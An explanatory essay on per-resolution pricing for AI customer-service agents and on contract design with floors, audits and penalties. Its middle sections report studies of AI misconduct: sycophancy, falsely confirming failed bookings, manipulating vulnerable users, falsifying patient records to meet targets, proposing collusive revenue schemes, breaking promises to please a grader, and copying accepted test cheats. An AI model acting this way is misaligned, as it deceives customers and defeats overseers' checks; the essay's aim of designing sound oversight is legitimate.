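Companies pay AI customer service vendors for each request the software resolves, which seems much closer to what the buyer wants than Medicare's practice of paying AI reviewers for refusing requests. But the vendor sees only the conversation, so it can't tell whether a customer who stops writing has solved the problem or given up. Customer satisfaction, the obvious balancing metric, is incomplete because customers who give up rarely answer surveys, and software can earn good ratings without solving the customer's problem.

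### What vendors bill as a resolution

Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions, costs $0.99 per resolution by chat or email. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the product's billing guide, Fin counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after the last answer without asking for more help (an assumed resolution). The buyer therefore pays $0.99 for a frustrated customer who leaves without saying anything. If customers later return to the same conversation for more help, Fin cancels the charge, even in a later billing period, but this rule doesn't cover customers who phone instead.

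Fin charges nothing when a customer asks for a person or when it can't answer. It does charge when it hands a case to staff because the buyer has instructed it to do so for that kind of request. If the buyer has Fin collect details before a handover, and a customer asks for a person but gives up when Fin requests those details, Fin still bills the conversation as resolved.

Zendesk, which sells help-desk software, also checks conversations where the customer goes silent. Since May 18, 2026, it has waited 72 hours and then had a language model read the conversation and judge whether the request was satisfactorily resolved. Zendesk charges for conversations that pass. The rest, which it calls "contained" resolutions, are free, as are handovers to staff. Amazon's AWS Marketplace lists a price of $1.50 per resolution, though Zendesk now negotiates prices for its new tiers. Zendesk's check is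 stricter than Fin's, but its own software decides what it can bill and judges only the text, so a confident wrong answer about a refund deadline could easily pass.

In the same month Zendesk changed the resolution rate it reports to buyers. The rate used to include only verified resolutions and now includes contained ones too, so Zendesk (2026) warned buyers that it might rise. A minimum resolution rate in a buyer's contract would have become easier to meet, with no change in the service.

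Salesforce, the largest of these vendors, charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent. According to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, a conversation counts as resolved if it has at least two turns, the customer's final feedback isn't explicitly negative, and the customer either finishes without going to a human or gives explicitly positive feedback. Silence counts as success after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, a Salesforce executive said the company can't see why customers leave. In its launch announcement, Salesforce (2026) promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but under this definition that holds only if the customer says so or asks for a person.

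Buyers can easily misread these terms. An August vendor comparison by CX Foundation (2026) reported that Salesforce charges for a resolution only after the customer confirms it. If a buyer disputes a bill, Salesforce offers transcripts and session counts to show that it applied its rules correctly, but these records don't establish whether the customer's problem was solved.

Sierra, another large vendor, publishes neither a price nor a standard definition. According to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, Sierra agrees on criteria with each buyer in advance and, in most cases, charges nothing for unresolved or escalated conversations. A buyer with bargaining power may get better terms this way, but outsiders can't compare the terms.

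### The same 1,000 conversations

Suppose a company's AI agent handles 1,000 customer conversations, each with at least two turns. The table shows how many of these conversations each vendor would bill for if Zendesk's check passes every solved case and 100 of the 150 cases where the customer gave up silently.

| What happened | Conversations | Fin bills | Zendesk bills | Salesforce bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
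| Customer confirms the answer worked | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Customer leaves silently, problem solved | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Customer leaves silently and gives up | 150 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Customer leaves silently, returns to the conversation the next day and gets a person | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Customer asks for a person and gets one | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI hands the case to staff, as the buyer instructed | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
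| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 650 | 750 |
| Bill at $1 each | | $800 | $650 | $750 |
| Bill at the listed price | | $792 | $975 | $1,500 |

At the same price of $1, the definition alone moves the bill from $650 to $800. If the buyer paid only when customers confirmed that the answer worked, it would pay $350, although the software solved 550 problems. At listed prices, each solved problem costs $1.44 with Fin, $1.77 with Zendesk and $2.73 with Salesforce. (Fin's figure includes the 100 planned handovers, which may be worth something to the buyer.)

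The terms also affect what the vendor gains from a guess. Suppose Fin is only 30% likely to have the right answer, and half of the customers who get a wrong one object or come back to the conversation. Answering earns

$0.99 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = $0.64

on average, while handing the customer to a person because it can't answer earns nothing. Like Medicare's recovery auditors and the WISeR companies, Fin loses only its fee when a case is reopened, so a guess is always at least as profitable as that kind of handover, apart from the small cost of computing. Fin also earns nothing if it asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply, but earns $0.99 if it guesses what the customer meant and the customer doesn't reply.

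No evidence shows that Fin or its competitors make their software guess more because they are paid per resolution. Buyers can read the transcripts and switch vendors. They also lose their own customers if the service is bad, which gives them a stronger reason to police a vendor than CMS has.

### Who rates the service

Some contracts already tie payment to customer satisfaction. Under Salesforce's contract, a negative rating at the end of the conversation cancels the $2 fee, and a positive one can earn Salesforce the fee even if the customer then went to a human agent. Crescendo, a smaller vendor, counts a resolution only if the ticket is closed and the customer's satisfaction rose during the conversation, according to CX Foundation. Fin's billing guide doesn't mention ratings.

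Ratings come only from customers who choose to give them. In the example, 750 customers dealt only with the AI before leaving, and it solved the problem for 550 of them, or 73%. Suppose 30% of those who confirmed the answer and 5% of those who left silently fill in a survey. That gives 105 ratings from the first group, 10 from silent customers whose problems were solved, and 10 from those whose problems were not. If everyone rates honestly, the survey shows 92% satisfaction. If another 100 customers left silently after bad answers, the score would fall only to about 88%, because just five of them would respond.

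This can make a published score hard to interpret. Salesforce reports a satisfaction score of 4.7, presumably out of five, and a resolution rate of 70% for the Help Agent on its own support site. Either customers in the other 30% of cases gave unusually high ratings, or few of them gave a rating.

A vendor that controls when the customer survey appears can ask for a rating right after a success but not after a handover to a human agent. Medicare, by contrast, surveys hospital patients after they have gone home.

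### Klarna's steady satisfaction score

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, has given one of the most detailed public accounts of a switch to AI service. The pressure came from its own wish to cut costs, since it wasn't paying a vendor a fixed price per resolution. Klarna introduced its assistant in 2024, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and paused hiring, according to the trade news site Customer Experience Dive (2025).

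In its first month, Klarna's AI assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents, according to OpenAI, whose models it uses. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Customer Experience Dive noted that Klarna's service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, and that the company reported steady customer satisfaction throughout.

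In a Bloomberg interview published on May 8, 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was hiring so that customers could always reach a person (summarized in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). News reports called this a reversal, but he disagreed. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* quotes him as saying that the AI assistant still handled about 1.3 million errands a month. In November 2025 he said it did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, and Klarna still reported that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. But in February 2026, according to Customer Experience Dive, he said there had been "too much focus on cost".

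Klarna's balancing metric showed no problem in any of these reports, but Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester said customers had complained that answers were generic and that the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions. The metric could miss these complaints because Klarna was comparing different kinds of work. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 70% of those with hard ones. If the company gives the easy questions to an AI system that satisfies 80%, the AI will score higher than the humans, who now handle only hard questions, even though fewer customers with easy questions are satisfied than before.

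The figures are Klarna's own, and it never published how many customers answered. The drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence that the assistant was solving problems, at least in its first month. It's also possible that the service was fine and Siemiatkowski was mainly repairing the company's image. Either way, Klarna hired people because of his view of the brand, and nobody has pointed to a score that prompted the hiring.

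### Software trained to win approval

Ratings can do more damage when a developer trains software on them, because the software then learns whatever earns a good rating. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model had also encouraged some users' anger and impulsive plans.

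In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new model. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Because OpenAI had made several changes at once, it could not say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

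Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small open models, mainly Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, on the approval of users simulated by another language model. In one of several roles, as a booking assistant, the model learned to tell customers that a booking had gone through when the booking system had returned an error, because customers gave their rating before they could find out. A contract that pays per resolution would also reward such false confirmations.

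Averages would hide some of this behavior. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Williams and colleagues tried continuing safety training and using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data. These remedies helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. The experiments are a worst case, since the users weren't real and the training rewarded little besides approval. They still show that a buyer can't rely on a small sample of ordinary conversations to find this problem.

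Later work with stronger models and real people found that users like some of the behavior that harms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the system again. The same problem could arise in customer service, which involves fewer personal conflicts but many customers who are wrong about what they are owed.

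Training an agent to sound friendlier can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and they were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when a user sounded sad. A vendor that tuned its agent for warmth to raise a satisfaction score could make its answers worse without knowing it.

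### Measures that are harder to please

Asking customers a week later would catch the booking assistant's lie, because by then they would know that they had no booking. An assistant's charm is less likely to affect answers to "Did your refund arrive?" than to "How satisfied were you?", and the buyer can often answer the first question from its own records. However, fewer people reply after a delay, and some will have forgotten the conversation.

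Measuring repeat contact doesn't depend on customers filling in a survey. The buyer should count it in its own records and across every channel, because vendors' definitions are narrower. Suppose that, of the 150 customers who gave up in the earlier example, 60 phone or email within two weeks. Fin's refund rule catches only the 50 who returned to the same conversation, while the buyer's records catch 110 of the 200 failures. The other 90 never contact the company again, which makes the repeat-contact rate look better, just as patients who die at home don't count as readmissions. A vendor could also reduce repeat contact by making it harder to reach anyone.

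Only a random sample can find those 90. The buyer has to draw it from all conversations, including abandoned ones, and follow up with the customers it picks instead of waiting for them to respond. In the example, 700 conversations ended with the AI and 150 of those customers had given up, so a sample of 100 of those conversations would turn up about 21 failures, give or take eight. Many customers won't answer the phone, so someone has to read their conversations and check their accounts.

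Checking 100 conversations at $10 each costs $1,000, more than Fin's bill for all 1,000 conversations. A buyer with 100,000 conversations and the same mix of customers could also check 100, with the same margin of error, for a little over 1% of its $79,200 bill. Finding a small group that the software treats differently, like the 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiments, would take a much larger sample or one aimed at the customers most at risk.

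## Experiments on AI agents that pursue a target under constraints

Hospital penalties changed care slowly, because managers had to persuade doctors and nurses who rarely received any of the money. An AI vendor can build the paid measure into its product, for example by training the system to close or refuse more requests. The new version then handles every case that way from the day the vendor installs it. A vendor that also wants the system to respect a balancing metric has to build that in too. Researchers have compared ways of doing this, some of which work better than others, and have tested what AI agents do when their targets conflict with rules.

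### How pay reaches the software

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception and disinformation rose even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

A measure that looks sensible can also do damage. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), researchers trained an agent to restock onions for a business in a benchmark and scored each morning's order separately. The scores rose, but the value of the business over 90 days fell. The scoring rewarded large onion orders and ignored their effects on storage, other products and later days.

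In both experiments, the researchers chose the target. In a company, staff and managers make that choice. Staff may object to a misleading product, and managers may fear losing customers or being sued. They can act against the vendor's financial interest, as Innovaccer did when it planned to approve every Medicare request. Without such people, the experiments in this section can show how software behaves once it has a target, but not how often a vendor would give it that target or sell the result.

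### A weight or a floor

A developer can add a second objective in two ways. One adds it with a weight:

maximize primary + weight × secondary

The other sets a floor:

maximize primary, subject to secondary ≥ minimum

A composite score in a contract resembles the weight, and a gate resembles the floor. Suppose the vendor that closes insurance cases can tune its system to one of three settings. In the table, each setting's score is its cases closed per hour plus a weight times its accuracy percentage.

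| Setting | Cases per hour | Accuracy | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 2 | Score, weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 99% | 149 | 248 | 347 |
| Moderate | 55 | 95% | 150 | 245 | 340 |
| Hasty | 90 | 80% | 170 | 250 | 330 |

The hasty setting scores highest at any weight below about 2.1, and the careful setting scores highest at any weight above it, so no weight selects the moderate setting. A floor of 95% accuracy does select it, because it closes more cases than the other setting that meets the floor.

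Suppose the vendor speeds up the hasty setting to 120 cases per hour. At a weight of 3, its score rises to 360, which beats the careful setting's 347. Accuracy then drops from 99% to 80%, even though the weight is unchanged. With the floor, accuracy stays at 95%. A weight of 4 would have prevented the drop, but the weight needed rises each time the vendor makes the hasty setting faster.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing can happen in a simple mathematical problem, where every weight either breaks the requirement or overshoots it and does much worse on the main target. Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. In one example, a neural network had to work without half of its parameters, and finding an acceptable weight took seven complete training runs. A method that aims at the requirement itself can meet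 it in one run. Such methods often adjust the weight automatically, raising it while the system is below the floor and lowering it when the system is above.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that floors make developers easier to hold accountable, which matters more for a contract. An outsider can check whether a system meets a floor and can see when the floor is lowered. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They accept weights for preferences that are open to compromise, and concede that a system that meets a floor on its training data may miss it on new cases. A buyer would therefore have to test whether the system meets the floor on live cases.

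### When the second measure is flawed too

A floor protects only what the buyer measures. Suppose the buyer estimates accuracy with software that reads the vendor's decision letters. The vendor finds a fourth setting whose letters are so convincing that the software rates it 96% accurate, when the true figure is 80%. This setting passes the 95% floor and closes 90 cases per hour, far more than the moderate setting, so it wins. It also wins at a weight of 3, with a score of 378. The floor still has one advantage over a weight, because the vendor gains nothing by raising the flawed rating above 95%, while a weight keeps rewarding more convincing letters.

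Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one model in place of human judges and trained a second to imitate its ratings. Optimizing a system too far for high ratings from the second model can lower its ratings from the first. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried to stop training on each measure once it no longer helped. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, rewarding it with one automated score for wording close to a reference reply and another for matching the reply's purpose. As either score rose, a separate set of text measures, used in place of human judgment, first improved and then got worse.

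Moskovitz and colleagues therefore trained the model to bring each score up to its turning point while otherwise changing as little as possible. Two versions of this method beat fixed weights, and one stayed more stable when trained three times as long. Aiming for the turning points exactly worked slightly better than treating them as minimums, which let one score drift too high. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Finding the right level still required some access to the true measure, so a buyer using this method would still need to check cases properly.

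Later work has often used the same approach for safety. Researchers rate helpfulness with one model and harm with another, then look for the most helpful system whose average harm stays under a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit. To guarantee that the excess is no larger than ε, the penalty per unit of excess has to be at least

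maximum reward / ε

With a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerated excess of 0.01, the full guarantee requires a penalty of 100. In practice the method uses a moderate penalty, which gives up part of the guarantee.

Moskovitz and colleagues also noted that their procedure comes with a guarantee only for the average of the versions it passes through, not for the final version, which a vendor would sell. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses that gap. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the limit while the system is in use, without retraining, by finding a single number that sets how heavily harm counts. A vendor could use this method to tighten a limit quickly, or to loosen one between audits.

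Because these limits apply to average harm, a system can meet them and still treat a small group badly, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

### Agents with a target and a rule

Most vendors will also steer their systems through instructions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one task, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model changed the other 25 patients' records to make them eligible.

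Each task had two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only told it that success depended on doing so. In results updated in 2026, the 12 models committed serious violations in 0% to 62.8% of their runs, and nine of them in at least a quarter. Without the order, the agent broke the rules in 139 of 473 pairs of runs. In another 50 pairs, it did so only when ordered to reach the target. When Li and colleagues had the models judge their own runs afterwards, the 11 that had committed violations recognized between 61% and 96% of them as unethical. A vendor therefore can't rely on a model's knowledge of the rules to prevent violations.

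A buyer can't rely on an earlier test. In two nearly identical tasks, the models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. In four of nine model families, the newer version did worse than its predecessor. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 21.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.1. A vendor that changes the underlying model mid-contract may be delivering a different service.

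These rates don't estimate how often such violations happen in real work. Li and colleagues deliberately built loopholes into some of the tasks, and other AI models judged the results without human verification. The researchers recommend training agents to treat rules as limits on what they may do, not as penalties to trade against the target, but their benchmark didn't test such training. The same reasoning supports setting a floor for a secondary metric in a contract instead of giving it a weight in the payment formula.

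Where a rule appears also affects whether an agent follows it, and a contract's balancing metrics usually appear in a document. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on 97 office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. The agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the instructions, and in 32.2% when it was in an internal document. Telling the agents to keep going until the work was done, and prompting them again when they stopped, raised these figures to 8.5% and 43.6%. A vendor paid per completed task has a reason to give its agents that kind of instruction.

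In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under this pressure, the agent had been shown the rule before it used any of the work tools. Violation rates ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models. The tasks were also harsher than most office work, because the agents had nobody to ask and could comply only by stopping.

Agents that each follow their own rules can still cause harm together. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which five service roles can each give a customer credits up to a limit. Every credit can be within its limit while the total exceeds the company's cap. The service still counts as complete, so only a check on the customer's total reveals the problem.

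In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026), AI agents ran competing firms in a simulated coffee trade. When both roasting firms had a revenue target, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so both could report higher revenue. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted.

### Systems that learn what the grader rewards

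Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores an agent's attempts and training favors what scores well. The agent may learn to do the task, or it may learn to do whatever the grader scores highly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these apart. They trained copies of the same model on two sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other said the reverse.

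Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool on a coding task, although it could complete the task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
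| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader far more than the early one did. The trend was similar for harmless matters of coding style, though weaker in some tests. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

For a buyer, the 9% matters as much as the 87%. The late version mostly kept its promise when its training documents said that honesty would score well, so a balancing metric could restrain a system like this. But the metric would not work wherever the system had learned that nobody was scoring honesty. Højmark and colleagues studied short coding tasks and a single training run without safety training, so a finished product may behave better than these versions did.

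### After one cheat succeeds

Vendors often run many agents that can read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

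An acceptance rule alone could prompt cheating. Of 68 agents told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated without seeing anyone else do so, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. A contract's definition of a paid resolution is also an acceptance rule, so a vendor that copies it into its agents' instructions may prompt the same behavior.

Catching a cheat afterwards only partly stopped other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Clawbacks could have the same weakness if a vendor's agents learn from a shared record of past cases. By the time the buyer takes back a payment, other agents may have copied the decision that earned it many times.

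An honest agent's warning in the team's chat worked better before the record labeled the cheat as accepted. Among agents who saw both the cheat and the warning, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already labeled as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of the others. The difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%) when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so a vendor might limit the spread by starting each case with a fresh agent.

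Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, and about 16,000 of the 20,111 agents ran on one OpenAI model. The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments had no human supervisor who could delete a bad case from the shared record, and Vaid leaves open whether deleting one would stop other agents from copying it.

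## Writing balancing metrics into a contract for an AI system

Suppose a city hires a company whose AI system will decide housing-benefit claims from low-income tenants who need help with their rent. The city receives 10,000 claims a quarter and pays $4 for each one the system closes. About 8,000 of the claims include everything the system needs, and it decides 2% of these wrongly. In the other 2,000, documents are missing or contradict one another, and a city caseworker has to call the tenant. If the system guesses on these claims instead of referring them, half of its guesses are wrong. These numbers are invented, but a city could estimate each of them by running the system on old claims before signing the contract.

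The vendor earns $32,000 a quarter if its system refers the doubtful claims and $40,000 if it guesses. Guessing earns the vendor an extra $8,000 a quarter but gives 1,000 more tenants the wrong answer.

### What to pay for

A city short of money might prefer to pay the vendor a share of the benefit payments it stops. The UK government tried something similar with human reviewers. In 2014 its tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), hired the US company Concentrix to look for error and fraud in tax credits, which topped up the incomes of families and low-paid workers, and paid it by results. The contract also had performance indicators, and Concentrix met 104 of the 242 that applied between November 2014 and September 2015, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into HMRC’s contract with Concentrix* (2017). HMRC expected to save £1 billion and saved an estimated £193 million.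 It ended the contract early after an outcry over claimants who had wrongly lost their tax credits, some of whom fell into serious hardship, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC not going back to private sector for tax credit checks* (2017).

The indicators seem to have done little to restrain Concentrix. HMRC raised the company's commission from 3.9% to 11% while Concentrix was missing more than half of its targets, according to *National Audit Office*, a City AM article on the audit. In a statement on Wired-Gov, the parliamentary committee that examined the contract blamed an inappropriate payment model and too little concern for customer service.

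The city in the example pays the same $4 for an approval and a refusal, so the vendor has no direct reason to prefer refusing. But two outcomes that pay the same can still differ in how easy they are to reach, as they did for Medicare's recovery auditors. Here, the easy option is to refuse a claim because a payslip is missing.

The contract therefore needs a strict definition of "closed". A claim counts as closed once the tenant has received a letter with the decision and the reasons for it. The vendor earns nothing for refusing a claim over missing documents unless it has asked for them twice and waited two weeks each time, and it earns no second fee if a claim comes back on the same facts. The city also assigns claims in order of arrival so that the vendor can't choose the easy ones. Doctors in New Jersey earned bonuses by choosing healthier patients.

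### One measure for each harm

The city then lists the ways in which a vendor could close more claims at somebody's expense, and gives each one a measure.

| Harm | Measure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals and wrong approvals | A caseworker decides a random sample of claims again | Penalty for each wrong decision |
| Tenants who give up | The sample includes claims that tenants withdrew or never finished | Same penalty, if the vendor's handling made an entitled tenant give up |
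| Delay | Days from the claim's arrival until the tenant has the letter | $0.50 per claim for each day after the 14th |
| Needless referrals | A caseworker checks a sample of referred claims | No direct charge; a high share triggers a review |
| Letters that tenants can't follow | Survey asking whether the tenant knows the reason for the decision | Report only |

The sample includes withdrawn claims because appeals and complaints, like WISeR's clawback, miss the people who give up. The clock for delays runs until the tenant has the letter because Zyter, the company reviewing Medicare requests in Arizona, could say that it met its deadlines while sending no decision letters. The charge grows daily so that the vendor doesn't abandon late claims, a risk that England's four-hour target created. A referral stops the daily charge, so a vendor that is running late has a reason to send claims to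 caseworkers instead of guessing. That could overload the caseworkers, so the city also checks referrals.

The survey doesn't affect payment because tenants will probably rate approvals higher than refusals, whether or not the decision was correct. That leaves two charges, one for errors and one for delay. If the city added more, it would risk diluting them, as happened with Medicare's two dozen hospital measures, each of which carried too little money to pay for a nurse.

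### Who checks the decisions

The vendor can't be the one to measure its own performance, and it may not want to share its results. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, describes a public agency that wanted to compare AI translation products. One vendor told the agency that its product's accuracy figure was proprietary.

Royall (2025) points out in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* that AI lacks the independent laboratories and certification processes that public buyers use in other fields, so the city can't rely on outside certification either. She argues that governments need benchmarks such as error rates to negotiate with vendors.

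The city draws the sample itself, at random, after the decision letters have gone out. An experienced caseworker decides each sampled claim again from the file, without seeing the system's answer. The vendor sends the city its record of every decision the same day, so it can't tidy a file after the city has picked it. As a baseline, caseworkers do the same with several hundred claims that people decided before the system was introduced. If the city's own staff got 4% wrong, demanding 1% from the vendor would make little sense.

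The caseworkers who check the vendor's decisions can make mistakes. In a sample of 400 decisions by the careful vendor, about eight are wrong. If the caseworker also marks 2% of the correct decisions as wrong, the vendor pays for about eight more errors that it didn't make. A second caseworker should therefore confirm each finding before the city charges for it.

The checkers should also report to the city's auditor rather than the benefits office, because the office saves money on every refusal, right or wrong, as Medicare does under WISeR.

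### How large the penalty has to be

Let *g* be what the vendor gains from a wrong closure, *a* the chance that an audit catches it and *P* what the vendor then loses, including the returned fee. A wrong closure earns the vendor *g* and costs it *a* × *P* on average, so it loses money only if

P > g / a

With a fee of $4 per closure and an audit of 5% of decisions, the penalty for a wrong closure has to be more than $80. It has to be that large, over twenty times the fee, because on average 19 out of 20 wrong closures are not audited, and the vendor keeps the $4 for each of them.

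The rule assumes that the vendor's system is certain to be wrong. A guess is wrong only some of the time, and the vendor keeps its fee whenever it guesses correctly. If *q* is the chance that the guess is wrong, the condition becomes

P > g / (a × q)

For the doubtful claims, where *q* is one half, the penalty has to exceed $160. Under the simple rule's $100 penalty, guessing would still be profitable. This city charges $200, which leaves a little room for error. If the checkers overlook one wrong decision in five, the chance of detection falls to 4%, and $200 is exactly the break-even point.

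The same formula is the best argument against paying the vendor for savings. If the vendor kept a tenth of the benefits it stopped and 5% of its decisions were audited, the penalty for wrongly refusing a family $6,000 a year would have to exceed $12,000 to deter it.

Even at $200, the vendor gains by guessing whenever it is more than 60% sure of being right. The city could raise the penalty further, but it can also pay for referrals. With a fee of *r* for each claim that the system passes to a caseworker with a complete file, the vendor gives up *r* when it guesses, and the condition is

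P > (g − r) / (a × q)

A referral fee of $2 cuts the break-even penalty for a guess with a 50% chance of being right from $160 to $80. If the city keeps the $200 penalty instead, the vendor will guess only when it is more than 80% sure. The 2,000 referrals cost $4,000 a quarter. The vendor could also refer easy claims, but it would earn $2 for each, against about $3.80 for closing one after expected penalties. It would therefore refer an easy claim only if closing it cost at least $1.80 more than referring it, which is unlikely for software.

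### The three versions side by side

The table compares three contracts without the referral fee. If audited accuracy falls below 95%, the multiplier cuts the quarter's pay by 10%, as WISeR's multiplier does at its lowest score, and the gate cancels the pay. The penalty contract charges the vendor $200 for each wrong decision found in a 5% audit. The figures exclude the vendor's costs and assume that the sample reflects the true error rate.

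| | Refers all doubtful claims | Guesses on 500 of them | Guesses on all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims closed | 8,000 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 160 (2.0%) | 410 (4.8%) | 1,160 (11.6%) |
| Pay with no second measure | $32,000 | $34,000 | $40,000 |
| Pay with a 10% multiplier | $32,000 | $34,000 | $36,000 |
| Pay with a gate | $32,000 | $34,000 | $0 |
| Pay with a penalty per error | $30,400 | $29,900 | $28,400 |

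Under the multiplier, the vendor earns most by guessing on everything, and the city gets only a discount on 1,000 extra wrong decisions. The gate rules out guessing on everything but not the middle column, where the vendor makes as many errors as the threshold allows. Only the penalty pays the vendor most for referring every doubtful claim, and even then a vendor that guesses on 500 claims earns only $500 less.

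Whether a vendor passes the gate depends partly on chance, because its error rate is measured from a sample. A vendor that guessed on 500 claims would have a true error rate just under the limit, and a sample of 425 decisions would put it over the limit in about two quarters out of five. A vendor that understood this would keep its error rate well below the limit, which is good for tenants. But an honest vendor with a true error rate of 4% would also fail about one quarter in eight by chance, and lose $32,000 each time.

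The gate also raises the stakes of disputes over individual errors. If 21 errors in a sample of 400 cancel the quarter's pay and 20 do not, a vendor with 21 errors gains $32,000 by overturning one finding. Under the penalty, it gains $200, which some vendors will still argue over but few will hire a lawyer to recover.

The contract can still use a floor to limit what the system may do, but not to decide whether the vendor gets paid. If audited errors reach 7.5%, a caseworker must approve each refusal before the system sends it, until a later sample comes out below 5%. The trigger is well above 5% to allow for sampling error. With a sample of 400, a vendor whose true error rate was 5% would reach the trigger by chance about once every 50 quarters.

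The penalty doesn't help the tenants whom the sample misses. If the audit finds eight wrong decisions, about 152 others remain uncorrected. When several errors have the same cause, such as misread payslips from one employer, the vendor should have to reopen every claim of that kind without a fee.

### Vendors who raise their price or stay away

Vendors will charge more under such a penalty, and will object that they can't bid at all, but the increase is easy to estimate. The careful vendor expects to pay for eight errors a quarter, or $1,600, which comes to 20 cents for each claim it closes, so it would bid about $4.20 instead of $4. A competitor that gets 6% of its decisions wrong expects to pay 60 cents a claim and must bid higher. The penalty therefore helps the city choose, because vendors that know they are inaccurate can't offer the lowest price without losing money. This works only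 if vendors know their own error rates, which is another reason to let them try the system on old claims before they bid.

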